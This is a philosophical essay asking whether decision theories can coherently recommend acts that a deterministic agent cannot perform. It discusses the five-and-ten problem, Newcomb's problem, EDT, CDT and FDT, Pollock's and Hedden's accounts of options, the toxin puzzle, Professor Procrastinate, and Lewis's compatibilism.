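# Can a decision theory sensibly recommend an action the agent cannot take?

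## The dilemma and the ideas it relies on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theories list the acts open to the agent, estimate how good the result of each would be, and recommend the act that comes out best. An act that a theory lists and evaluates is called an option. This method has a problem when the agent is deterministic, meaning that its own state and situation fix what it will do.

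Suppose a computer program must pick up either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. The program is deterministic, so it always does the same thing when run from the same state in the same situation, and its code leads it to take the $5. Any sensible decision theory recommends the $10, but the program will not take it, and there seems to be a sense in which it cannot. If the programmer had written the code so that the program takes the $10, the recommendation would match the program's behavior, but it would seem pointless because the program was going to take the $10 anyway.

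Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss this choice as the five-and-ten problem. They contrast a video-game player, who sits outside the game and can try any button, with an agent that is part of its world. Such an agent wants the best act, but which act it takes is itself a fact about that world, and it only ever takes one. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identify two difficulties. The first is to say which acts a deterministic procedure could have taken, when it will take exactly one. The second, which remains even with a list of those acts, is to say what would happen if a deterministic part of the world did something that it does not do. A statement about what would happen if something false were true is called a counterfactual, and Soares and Fallenstein think nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of the counterfactuals that a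 decision requires.

### The argument in four steps

Let A stand for the act that the agent will in fact perform. The dilemma then runs as follows.

1. The agent is deterministic and will do A.
2. So A is the only act the agent can do.
3. A decision theory that recommends anything other than A recommends the impossible, and is incoherent.
4. A decision theory that recommends A changes nothing, and is useless.

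If all four steps hold, every recommendation to a deterministic agent is either incoherent or useless. A recommendation to take the $10 would be incoherent for the program that will take the $5 (step 3) and useless for the program that will take the $10 (step 4). A theory could avoid both charges by recommending nothing, and some philosophers think it should do so for certain agents. The argument does not depend on the details of any one theory, and if human beings are deterministic, it applies to every human choice as well as to computer programs.

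Each step after the first needs further support. Step 2 moves from what the agent is certain to do to what the agent is able to do, and that move needs a defense. Step 3 relies on the principle that "should" implies "can", meaning that an agent should do something only if it is able to do it. Step 4 assumes that a recommendation's only use is to change the behavior of the agent who receives it. The argument as a whole also works only if the inability in step 2 and the impossibility in step 3 are of the same kind.

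Some decision theorists include a version of "can" in their theory from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* restricts the rule of choosing the best option to problems in which the agent has direct control of every option, meaning she can adopt any of them immediately and at will. A defender of the dilemma could ask how a deterministic agent ever meets that condition.

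### Determinism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a loose working definition on which determinism is true of a world if and only if, given how things are at some time, natural law fixes how they go from then on.

Step 1 requires only that the agent be deterministic, not the whole universe. An ordinary chess program is a deterministic agent even if radioactive decay is random, because decay in distant atoms doesn't affect its next move. So even if physicists showed that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, the dilemma would still arise for any agent whose choices are unaffected by the randomness.

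Determinism also implies nothing about what anyone knows. A program that will take the $5 may have no information about this until it finishes its computation, and a person who believes in determinism usually doesn't know what they will choose tomorrow. Much of the later argument depends on the difference between an agent whose act is fixed and an agent who *knows* which act is fixed.

Whether step 2 follows from step 1 is an old question in the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that determinism is consistent with free choice. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* discusses one group of compatibilists, who think the ability to act otherwise consists in what a person would have done, or was disposed to do, had things been different. On that account, a woman who stays seated may have been able to stand, because she would have stood if she had wanted to. Incompatibilists tend to reject this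 analysis. The forum post *Time's arrow greater than decision theory* accepts something close to step 2, claiming on the basis of physics that no alternative acts exist for an agent to have taken. Yet it also treats it as an empirical fact that the world is full of agents who act for the sake of their future well-being.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists measure how much an agent wants an outcome by a number, the outcome's utility. Agents seldom know which outcome an act will lead to, so the theory weights each utility by a probability. For an option X, and for a set of possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on, exactly one of which obtains, the expected utility of X is

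$$EU(X) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } X)\cdot U(X \text{ and } S_i).$$

To score an option X, the theory multiplies the probability of each state if the agent does X by the utility of doing X in that state, then adds up the products. It recommends the option with the highest total.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing without having studied is worth 5 to her, and passing after studying is worth 1, since she gave up her fun. Failing without having studied is worth −2, and failing after studying is worth −8. The totals are:

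- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study.

The calculation needs a value for each option, although the student will take only one. Suppose that she is a deterministic agent and that she will study. The theory recommends studying only because 0.1 is greater than −0.6, and −0.6 is the value of an act she will not perform. A theory that evaluated only the single act A would have no grounds for calling it the best. So a theory has to evaluate acts the agent will not perform on both sides of the dilemma, including the side where theory and agent agree.

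### Newcomb's problem and two rival theories

The two best-known decision theories interpret the phrase "if X" in the formula differently. The standard example used to separate them is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor whose forecasts of such choices have been right 99% of the time has already made a forecast about her and left. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to one-box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to two-box.

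| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should do the act whose performance would be the best news. It reads "the probability of S if X" as an ordinary conditional probability, P(S | X), which equals P(S and X) divided by P(X). Learning that she had taken only the closed box would make the agent 99% confident that it was full. Learning that she had taken both would make her 99% confident that it was empty. If one counts each dollar as one unit of utility, the totals are:

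- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should do what can be expected to cause the best results. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so the probability that it is full, *p*, must be the same for both options. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing has 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it regardless of the predictor's 99% record.

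Many later arguments about determinism use a form of CDT given by the philosopher David Lewis. He divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Two of these matter in Newcomb's problem, one for a full box and one for an empty box. CDT evaluates each option by how well it would turn out if each hypothesis were true, weighted by the agent's confidence in that hypothesis.

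Philosophers have argued about the right answer for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that this doesn't show that taking one box makes people richer. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying the expensive ticket didn't make them rich. Two-boxers also argue that a well-meaning friend who had looked inside the closed box would advise taking both, whatever she saw.

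The predictor can hardly be this reliable unless something about the agent revealed her choice beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the limiting case, in which the agent is deterministic and the predictor has a perfect model of her, so the model and the agent always produce the same act. CDT recommends taking both boxes even if such an agent is certain to take only one, which puts her in the same position as the program that takes the $5. Yudkowsky and Soares favor a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should ask which output of her own decision function would give the best results. FDT recommends one-boxing because the predictor's model and the agent in effect compute the same function.

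### What "impossible" can mean

There are at least five reasons to call an act impossible, and one can apply without the others.

The strictest kind of impossibility is logical. A program's code and input imply its output, just as the rules of arithmetic imply that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares use this sum to illustrate that a decision function cannot give different outputs on different days for the same input. If the function outputs "take the $5", then the statement that it outputs "take the $10" on the same input is mathematically false. A counterfactual that supposes such a statement is true is called a counterpossible, because its "if" part is logically impossible. This impossibility applies only to the function's output. A cosmic ray could, without contradiction, strike the hardware and make the machine pick up the $10, but the machine would then have stopped computing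 the function its programmer wrote.

An act can also be impossible given the past and the laws of nature. There is no contradiction in a person raising her arm instead of lowering it, but in a deterministic world the distant past and the laws together imply that she lowers it. *Decision-making under determinism* sets out the resulting problem that one cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed and still vary her choice. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, states that on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if she had chosen otherwise, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. This is awkward for CDT in particular, because CDT is supposed to hold constant whatever a present choice does not affect, and the past and the laws are the clearest examples.

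Philosophers disagree about whether an agent is *unable* to perform an act that is impossible given the past and the laws of nature. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) allow compatibilists to say that a person is able to accept a bet even though determinism rules out her accepting it. They add that this does not settle what she should do, because it can still be irrational to aim at an outcome that she is certain would break the laws of nature. An agent who merely believes in determinism is rarely in this position, since she does not know which of the outcomes she is considering are ruled out by the laws.

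Psychological impossibility is more familiar. A man with a severe phobia may be unable to pick up a spider, though his hand works and no law of physics rules out picking up spiders. The philosopher John Pollock builds counterexamples to classical decision theory from cases in which an agent may be unable to perform an act, or even to try. An agent who is unsure whether she can carry out an act needs to allow for the chance of failure, which is left out of any calculation that assumes she will perform it.

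An agent may also be unable to find an act by computation. Each turn of a safe's dial is easy, but someone with an hour and no clue to the twelve-digit combination cannot open the safe on purpose. Similarly, a chess program with a time limit often cannot find the best move in a complicated position. Soares and Fallenstein want to define an ideal procedure that would identify the best act in any situation. They say that nobody could run it, but they want it as a definition of a good decision, against which to judge the rougher methods that an agent can use.

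Finally, an agent's own certainty can make an act impossible from its point of view. If the program is certain that it will not take the $10, it gives "I take the $10" a probability of zero. EDT then has to divide by that zero. Demski and Garrabrant write out the result:

$$P(S \mid X) = \frac{P(S \text{ and } X)}{P(X)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined. So EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem comes with a proviso, as Yudkowsky and Soares note: it recommends one-boxing unless the agent is already certain that she will two-box. A little artificial doubt removes the zero and can bring in something worse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. Supposing that it takes that act, the agent ought to conclude that it has been damaged, and it would pay a good deal to have someone reset it. The evidence has swamped the merits of the act.

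The agent's certainty about what it will do is a belief, and it may be mistaken. A program with a faulty description of its own code could be certain that it will take the $5 and then take the $10. Philosophers also disagree about whether a deliberating agent should have such beliefs at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still making up her mind has no degree of belief about what she will do. James Joyce replies that she may sensibly assign probabilities to her own acts, and that CDT, unlike EDT, does not need these probabilities.

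Given these distinctions, steps 2 and 3 may rely on different senses of "can". Determinism supports step 2 only if "can do" means "can do given the past and the laws", or, for a program, "can do without contradicting its own code". But the principle that "should" implies "can" is appealing mostly because of cases that involve a different kind of inability. It seems wrong to tell a man that he should lift a car off a child when he lacks the strength, and determinism plays no part in that judgment. Defenders of the dilemma have to show that the principle still holds when an action is impossible because of determinism.

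### Where the main answers part ways

Philosophers who restrict options to acts within the agent's power accept step 3 and revise the list of options accordingly, as Mullen (2018) does by counting only decisions as options. Compatibilists reject step 2, arguing that an agent who is certain to take the $5 may still be able to take the $10. Researchers who study how a program evaluates its own acts can grant step 2 in its logical sense and reject step 3, if they can give "what would happen if it took the $10" a definite meaning. This is hard to do, as Demski and Garrabrant's example shows, in which a program takes the $5 because of a valid proof. Others reject both steps 3 and 4 because they use decision theory to judge choices or design agents, and a judge or designer can use a verdict that the agent cannot act on.

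Some philosophers also accept much of the conclusion. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, holds that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, because one of the two values she is trying to compare does not exist. Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, argues more narrowly that the mere possibility of a predetermined choice leaves CDT's expected utilities undefined unless its defenders give something up. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, rejects the charge of incoherence in step 3 by changing the method of evaluation, so that EDT applies whenever the agent assumes that her act is determined by facts her decision does not affect.

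## The view that only actions within the agent's power may be recommended

Philosophers who accept step 3 of the dilemma can keep a decision theory from recommending impossible acts by leaving them off its list of options. Every decision theory needs some such restriction, whatever its defenders think about determinism. Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that the expected-utility formula gives a value to any statement. The statement that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, for example, gets a higher value than anything a person could do this afternoon, but nobody should try to make it true, because nobody can. The hard part is saying what an agent can do, especially when she is unsure of this herself.

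### Acts the agent may fail to perform

Suppose someone would rather go to a movie than stay home with a book. She can get there only by bus, and she thinks there is an even chance that the drivers are on strike. The possible strike matters to her choice, but it doesn't affect the expected utility of going to the movie, which is an average over outcomes in which she goes. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, concludes that the standard formula gives sensible advice only about acts that an agent cannot fail to perform. He calls the assumption that acts meet this condition "action omnipotence" and argues that none do.

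Treating an act as an option when the agent may fail to perform it can lead to a large error. Suppose an agent can either attempt an act worth 100, with a 10% chance of success and nothing if she fails, or do an easy act worth 20. If she lists the acts themselves as her options, their values are 100 and 20, and the formula recommends the risky act. Decision analysts usually correct this by listing attempts instead. Attempting the risky act is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she should choose the easy one.

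Pollock once thought that this correction was enough, because an agent can always try. Cases like this one changed his mind. Someone shows a woman a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and then asks her to paint it red. Nothing she could do would count as trying, because she believes the block is gone. She would be equally unable to try if the burning were a trick that fooled her. But if the block had burned without her knowing, she could try, for instance by switching on paint sprayers that she thinks are pointing at it.

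The chance of being unable to try therefore has to enter the calculation too, and simply multiplying by it gives wrong answers. In Pollock's example, an agent will receive $10 whatever she does. Act A would bring her another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try it. Act B would certainly bring her another $1. A is clearly the better choice, since a 50% chance of $10 beats a sure $1. But trying A leads to a total of $20, and half of that is $10, while B leads to a total of $11. The mistake is to discount the $10 that she gets in any case. Pollock's formula discounts only what the attempt adds:

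$$EU(A) = P(\text{can try } A)\times\big[V(\text{try } A) - V(\text{nothing} \mid \text{can try } A)\big].$$

Here V is ordinary expected value, and "nothing" means doing none of the acts under consideration. A now scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1.

The same formula applies to the choice between the risky 100 and the sure 20. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the agent is also unsure whether she will get the chance to make the risky attempt.

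| How the theory scores the acts | Risky act | Easy act |
|---|---|---|
| As acts she is sure to perform | 100 | 20 |
| As attempts | 10 | 20 |
| By Pollock's formula, with a 50% chance of being able to attempt the risky act | 5 | 20 |

Pollock admits that the formula looks tailored to the examples. He defends it by proving that it ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of certain conditional policies, each of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A". He argues that choosing an act amounts to adopting such a policy, because an agent always decides a little ahead of time and cannot be certain what she will be able to try when the time comes. An agent who turns out to be unable to try can still follow the policy, so a theory that recommends such policies does not recommend something she cannot do.

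### Options as decisions

Hedden keeps the ordinary formula but changes which options it evaluates. His subject is the "should" that depends on an agent's beliefs. If someone reasonably believes that the pills in her hand are painkillers, then in this sense she should give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are actually rat poison. Hedden argues that an option, for this kind of "should", must be something the agent can do and believes she can do. He also requires that two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

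Ordinary acts fail these tests. Jane, a hiker, reaches a fast creek that comes up to mid-thigh. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If her options are all the acts within her power, the theory recommends fording the creek, although she has no way of knowing that this is good advice. It also recommends something different for a twin who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to get across. If a hiker's options are instead whatever she *believes* she can do, the theory will sometimes recommend an act she cannot perform, because she is overconfident.

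So Hedden counts only the decisions that an agent can make at that moment. Jane and her twin can each decide to ford the creek, to look for a crossing upstream, or to turn back. He argues that an agent's beliefs and desires alone determine which decisions she can make. On one account, which he adapts from the philosopher Michael Bratman, an agent can decide to do something unless she believes she would fail to do it if she decided to.

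Pollock had already objected to this idea. In his example, deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, even though she would come to enjoy the campaign, so the value of deciding to run is a poor guide to the value of running. Hedden, however, thinks the bad effects of deciding should count. He imagines someone who wants to skip church and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away but forgives those who oversleep. If she thinks she is more likely to miss church by oversleeping than by deciding to, staying home may look like a good option when she evaluates it as an act. But she can't decide to oversleep, and she believes God would punish her for deciding to stay home.

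Hedden has the stronger argument in this exchange if the question is what to decide now, but his answer to a second objection is less satisfying. Pollock often decides to go to the grocery store and then gets distracted all afternoon. That tendency lowers the value of deciding to go, but it does not seem to show that he shouldn't go. On Hedden's view, the theory evaluates the decision to go and does not separately evaluate going.

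A more serious difficulty is that circumstances outside the agent's mind can block a decision. Hedden discusses a demon who watches a person's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. Suppose this decision looks best to her. She should not make any other decision, because the others look worse, and she should not make this one, because she can't. Hedden concludes that there is nothing she should do, and that the requirements of rationality do not apply to agents in her position.

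### What an agent can know about its own powers

The demon is an extreme case of a general problem, which Schwarz presents as an argument in *The Mystery of Agency*. What an agent should do in light of her information depends only on that information. If she should do something, she can do it, so her information must establish that she can. It must also establish that she can't do anything better, since otherwise she should do the better act instead. But people are often wrong or uncertain about their own abilities.

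Schwarz tests the argument on a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which. She should give drug A. Now suppose that someone has secretly thrown drug A away and filled its package with the lethal drug. Jill cannot give drug A, so Schwarz says that she should give the drug in drug A's package. She is nearly certain that she can do that, but the package might be empty, or she might be about to have a seizure. To allow for such doubts, her option must be described as trying or deciding to give a drug, rather than giving it. Schwarz uses the word "willings" for whatever options remain once all such doubts are allowed for. He suggests that it sounds natural to say that Jill should give drug A because people ignore remote possibilities,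 such as seizures, in everyday talk.

Hedden's proposal that options are decisions was meant to avoid such problems, but Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that it has problems of its own. An adequate description of an option must leave out whatever the agent doesn't know. A walker who picks a berry that might be a blueberry or might be poisonous should not list "eat a blueberry" as an option, because that description removes the risk of poisoning from the calculation. The description must also be detailed enough to distinguish the option from every other act the agent could choose. These demands conflict in the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. "Decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these settings.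 A description that did would specify angles and forces, and he could not recognize it as his own choice.

Schwarz's solution starts from how engineers build robots. A robot's decision program selects a motor command X. The robot needs only a label for X and probabilities learned from experience, such as an 80% chance of moving left after issuing X and a 20% chance of staying where it is. It does not need to represent X as "move left", because the command may fail on a slippery floor. Schwarz proposes that human options are also such labels. A label implies nothing about the outside world, so the agent's ignorance of the world cannot make it a bad description. The probabilities attached to the label account for the chance of failure, which Pollock had to add to the formula.

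The proposal handles the berry and marksman cases well, but the demon case remains a problem. An agent may have a label for turning left even though a demon prevents her from issuing the command. In a variant, the demon switches her decisions, so an agent with good reason to turn left decides to turn right. Schwarz sets these cases aside, as Hedden does, and restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

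Schwarz concedes more in *The Mystery of Agency*, where he says that nothing that happens in a brain or a robot has all the features of a willing, which the agent can always perform and always knows she can perform. He thinks willings are useful fictions, because an agent built to treat its commands as always available can choose efficiently. This explains how an agent's perspective can determine what it "can" do. It also weakens the claim that "should" implies "can", since the ability belongs partly to the agent's model of itself.

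### Agents unsure whether they can decide

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, looks for a theory that still works when agents are wrong about their powers of decision. He begins with a choice between two levers, each of which pays $100 when pulled. The first always works, and the second jams half the time. An agent who compares "pull the first lever" with "pull the second" values both at $100, although she should plainly pull the first. The same problem arises if she thinks the second has only a 1% chance of jamming. Mullen concludes that in ordinary cases an option must be something the agent is *certain* she can do. For other reasons he prefers decisions to outward acts, so he counts as options all the decisions she is certain she can make.

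Someone may be certain that he can decide to quit smoking and yet be unable to because of his addiction. Mullen therefore keeps the list of options and changes the usual rule, that an agent should carry out the best option, to the rule that she should do *as much as she can* of it. Suppose the best option is to pull a lever, but a demon would stop the agent just before she succeeded. Then she should try to pull it. If she could not even decide to pull it, there would be nothing she should do. Hedden reaches the same verdict in this last case, but Mullen doesn't need Hedden's claim that an agent's own mind determines which decisions she can make.

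The remaining case is an agent who is unsure whether she can make a decision. Mullen describes a hiker, Brenda, at another raging creek. She slightly prefers crossing and continuing her hike to going home, but she suspects that a demon will strike her down just as she is about to decide to cross. Intuitively, she should go home. "Decide to cross" is no use as an option because she has already escaped the demon in every possibility in which she makes that decision, so the calculation leaves out the danger.

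To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that continuing the hike is worth 10, going home 8, doing neither 0, and death −100, and that Brenda is 90% confident that no demon will stop her.

- Deciding to cross is worth 10, because the possibilities in which she dies are left out.
- Pollock's formula gives crossing 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9. It assumes that if she is unable to try, she simply does nothing, so it too leaves out her death.
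- Going home is worth 8.

Both methods recommend that she head for the creek. Mullen replaces the decision with the counterfactual *if Brenda were able to decide to cross, she would decide to cross*. This can be true even if the demon strikes, because she may be fully set on crossing when he stops her. If supposing it true leaves her 90% confidence unchanged, its value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, which is lower than the value of going home.

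It sounds odd for a theory to recommend a counterfactual, and Mullen considers this objection. In his framework, every option is a proposition for the agent to make true, and a counterfactual is a proposition too. Even so, the list now includes options very different from acts such as crossing a creek.

### The toxin puzzle

Anyone who treats decisions as options has to explain what happens when someone offers a reward for the decision alone. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a woman one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by morning. She may then change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

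By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this now, so she expects not to drink it, and it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to. The contract forbids her to give herself a reason to drink, such as by hiring someone to kill her if she refuses, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, because people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

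If deciding to drink the toxin is one of the agent's options, it has by far the highest expected utility, so the theory recommends it. If she is unable to make that decision, the theory has recommended the impossible after all. Hedden uses the puzzle to support Bratman's account of what an agent can decide. On that account, the agent cannot decide to drink because she believes that she would not drink even if she decided to. Deciding to drink is therefore not one of her options, and she is not irrational for missing the million.

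That reply depends on a disputed account of decision. Hedden mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's view that a prisoner on the way to interrogation can decide not to betray her comrades even though she knows she will break under torture. If Anscombe is right, the woman in the toxin puzzle may be able to decide to drink, and then she should. Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* instead counts a decision as available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs or desires would lead her to make it. Someone who wanted to be ill tomorrow could easily decide to drink, so the decision may pass this test, though Schwarz leaves open which changes count as possible. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen focus on how rationally forming an intention is connected to rationally carrying it out. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticizes both of them and examines Kavka's own conclusions.

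On Bratman's account, an agent can lose an option because of what she expects to do later. But she can still have an option that she expects not to take. A driver may be sure that she will turn left and still believe that she would turn right if she decided to. The woman in Kavka's story does not believe that she would drink the toxin if she decided to, because she expects to abandon the decision.

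### Professor Procrastinate

Predictions about one's own conduct also cause trouble when the conduct is possible. In a 1986 case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining.

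Actualists say that the professor should decline, because whether he should accept depends on what he would do afterward, and he would write nothing. Possibilists say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They can object that actualism lets him escape a duty by being lazy. Actualists can reply that if he follows the possibilists' advice, he will predictably produce the worst result.

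Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0. The possibilist compares the best plan, worth 10, with declining, worth 5. On the version of actualism that uses the professor's own beliefs, the value of accepting depends on how likely he thinks he is to write. If he puts the chance at 20%, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he should decline. Accepting would be the better choice only if he thought the chance was above 50%.

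The case may also produce contradictory advice. Accepting and writing is the best thing he can do, which suggests that he should accept and write, and therefore that he should accept. But it also seems that he should decline. According to Hedden, Jackson and Pargetter hold both that he should accept and write and that he should decline. They deny that this traps him, because if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he should have declined.

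Hedden's own solution allows only one list of options. The professor can decide to decline, or decide to accept without settling whether he will write. On Bratman's account he cannot decide to accept *and* write, since he doesn't believe that he would carry this out. Given what he expects, he should decide to decline, and no other verdict conflicts with this one. Hedden denies that this fully excuses the professor, who may deserve criticism for lacking self-control, or for believing without good evidence that he would procrastinate, even though declining was the right decision.

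This is a reasonable way to separate present choices from future ones. The professor treats his later failure as a fact about the world, much like the bus strike, and treats his reply to the invitation as open. But if he is deterministic, his reply is as fixed as his later failure, so a defender of the restriction on options needs some reason to treat them differently.

### The list for a deterministic agent

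Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* argues that no such reason exists if "can" has its strictest sense. No choice can affect the distant past or the laws of nature, and in a deterministic world only the choice the agent will make is consistent with both. Schwarz adds that a compatibilist account of *freedom* does not by itself solve the problem, because an agent with only one option has nothing to choose between, however free she is.

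Evaluating decisions instead of acts makes no difference here. The past and the laws of nature fix Jane's decision at the creek as firmly as her steps, and a robot's commands as firmly as its movements. Pollock's policies and Mullen's counterfactuals help agents who are uncertain about what they can do, but they cannot add a second option if only one is possible given the past and the laws.

The program that will take the $5 therefore has only one option. That option trivially has the highest expected utility, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend it. The recommendation is coherent, as the restriction's defenders wanted. But the same reasoning would lead the theories to recommend burning both bills if that is what the program will do. This is the uselessness described in step 4. Under the restriction, none of the theories implies that the program that takes the $5 chose badly.

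Philosophers who restrict options to what the agent can do rarely mean that a deterministic agent's only option is the one it takes. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz accepts that there is a sense of "can" in which determinism leaves agents able to do only what they actually do, but says decision theory does not use it. On his test, an agent can choose differently if different beliefs or desires would have led to a different decision. The restriction answers the dilemma only when combined with a test like this, which counts a program that is certain to take the $5 as able to take the $10.

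## The view that a determined agent can still do otherwise

Compatibilists reject step 2 of the dilemma, so they need a sense in which the program that will take the $5 can still take the $10. Some base this sense on an account of what it is to be able to do something. Others base it on what an agent must believe, or leave undecided, for an act to be open to it while it deliberates. These approaches usually give the same answers about ordinary choices, but they give different answers when an agent doesn't know that an act is impossible or already knows what it will do.

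### Ability as what would happen if the agent chose

According to the conditional analysis of ability, an agent is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to (or, in some versions, tried to). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume, who in 1748 defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines. Hume thought this definition showed that the old dispute about freedom and necessity was merely verbal. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) list G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer among the later defenders of the conditional analysis.

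Determinism does not threaten ability in this sense, because a conditional can be true when its "if" part is false. Suppose the program scores both bills and directs a robot arm to pick up the one with the higher score, but a scoring error favors the $5. If the scores had favored the $10, the arm would have picked it up, so the program is able to take the $10. If someone had glued the $10 to the table, the arm would have failed to pick it up even if the scores had favored it, so the program would have been unable to take it. The analysis also correctly implies that the man who lacks the strength to lift a car off a child is unable to do so, since he would fail if he tried.

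The conditional analysis gives the wrong answer about people who cannot choose. In a 1968 example, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines that someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and is unable to touch one. It may still be true that he would take one if he chose to, in which case the analysis wrongly implies that he is able to take one. Adding that he must also be able to *choose* the candy doesn't help, because the analysis would have to explain this further ability by what he would choose if he chose to choose it. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, mentions this regress among the familiar problems.

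Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Donald Davidson replaced the choice with beliefs and desires that would make the act reasonable, but Lehrer's man cannot have the desire. Matthew Mandelkern and his coauthors hold that someone can do an act if there is some "practically available" action such that, if he tried it, he would do the act. The difficulty is then to explain what makes an action available. Michael Fara treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. He can point out that dispositions in general do not match simple conditionals, since a glass may be fragile even if some device would turn it to steel just before anything struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records doubts about whether this account handles Lehrer's candy example.

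A defender of step 2 can use Lehrer's case to argue that every deterministic agent is in the same position with the acts it won't choose as Lehrer's man is with the candy, since it would perform the act if it chose to but will never choose to. To answer this argument, a compatibilist has to explain how an aversion differs from an ordinary preference.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis's 1981 essay "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" answers Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, explain the argument with the example of a judge who has just put her hand down on her desk. She was not tied up or hypnotized, and it seems natural to think that she was able to raise her hand instead. But if determinism is true, the past or the laws of nature would have been different had she raised it. Van Inwagen holds that nobody is ever able to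 do anything of which that is true.

Lewis replied that there are two claims one might make about the judge:

- She was able to break a law, by an act that would itself have been a law-breaking event or would have caused one.
- She was able to do something such that, had she done it, some event would have broken a law.

A compatibilist needs only the second claim. Lewis thought that if the judge had raised her hand, a small event contrary to the actual laws, which he called a divergence miracle, would have happened shortly beforehand. Perhaps a few neurons would have fired that in fact did not fire. Her hand would then have gone up lawfully, and raising it would not have caused the miracle, which came first. But raising her hand faster than light would itself break a law, and Lewis's view does not imply that she can do that.

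Van Inwagen has called Lewis's essay the finest ever written in defense of compatibilism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will* quotes the compliment and defends Lewis against van Inwagen's published response. Kuźniar (2021) argues in *On the Concept of a Law-Breaking Event* that Lewis defined such events too narrowly. *Breakin' the Law* concedes that an ability to break laws would defeat the Consequence Argument but denies that it would give agents the control they need to act freely.

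The reply helps less when the agent is a program. If the program had taken the $10, the miracle might have been a transistor switching when it should not have. The machine would then have taken the $10 because of a fault, much as Soares and Fallenstein's agent takes the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. Lewis's distinction may show that the past and the laws do not make the program unable to take the $10, but it does not change the logical fact that this code, given this input, outputs "take the $5".

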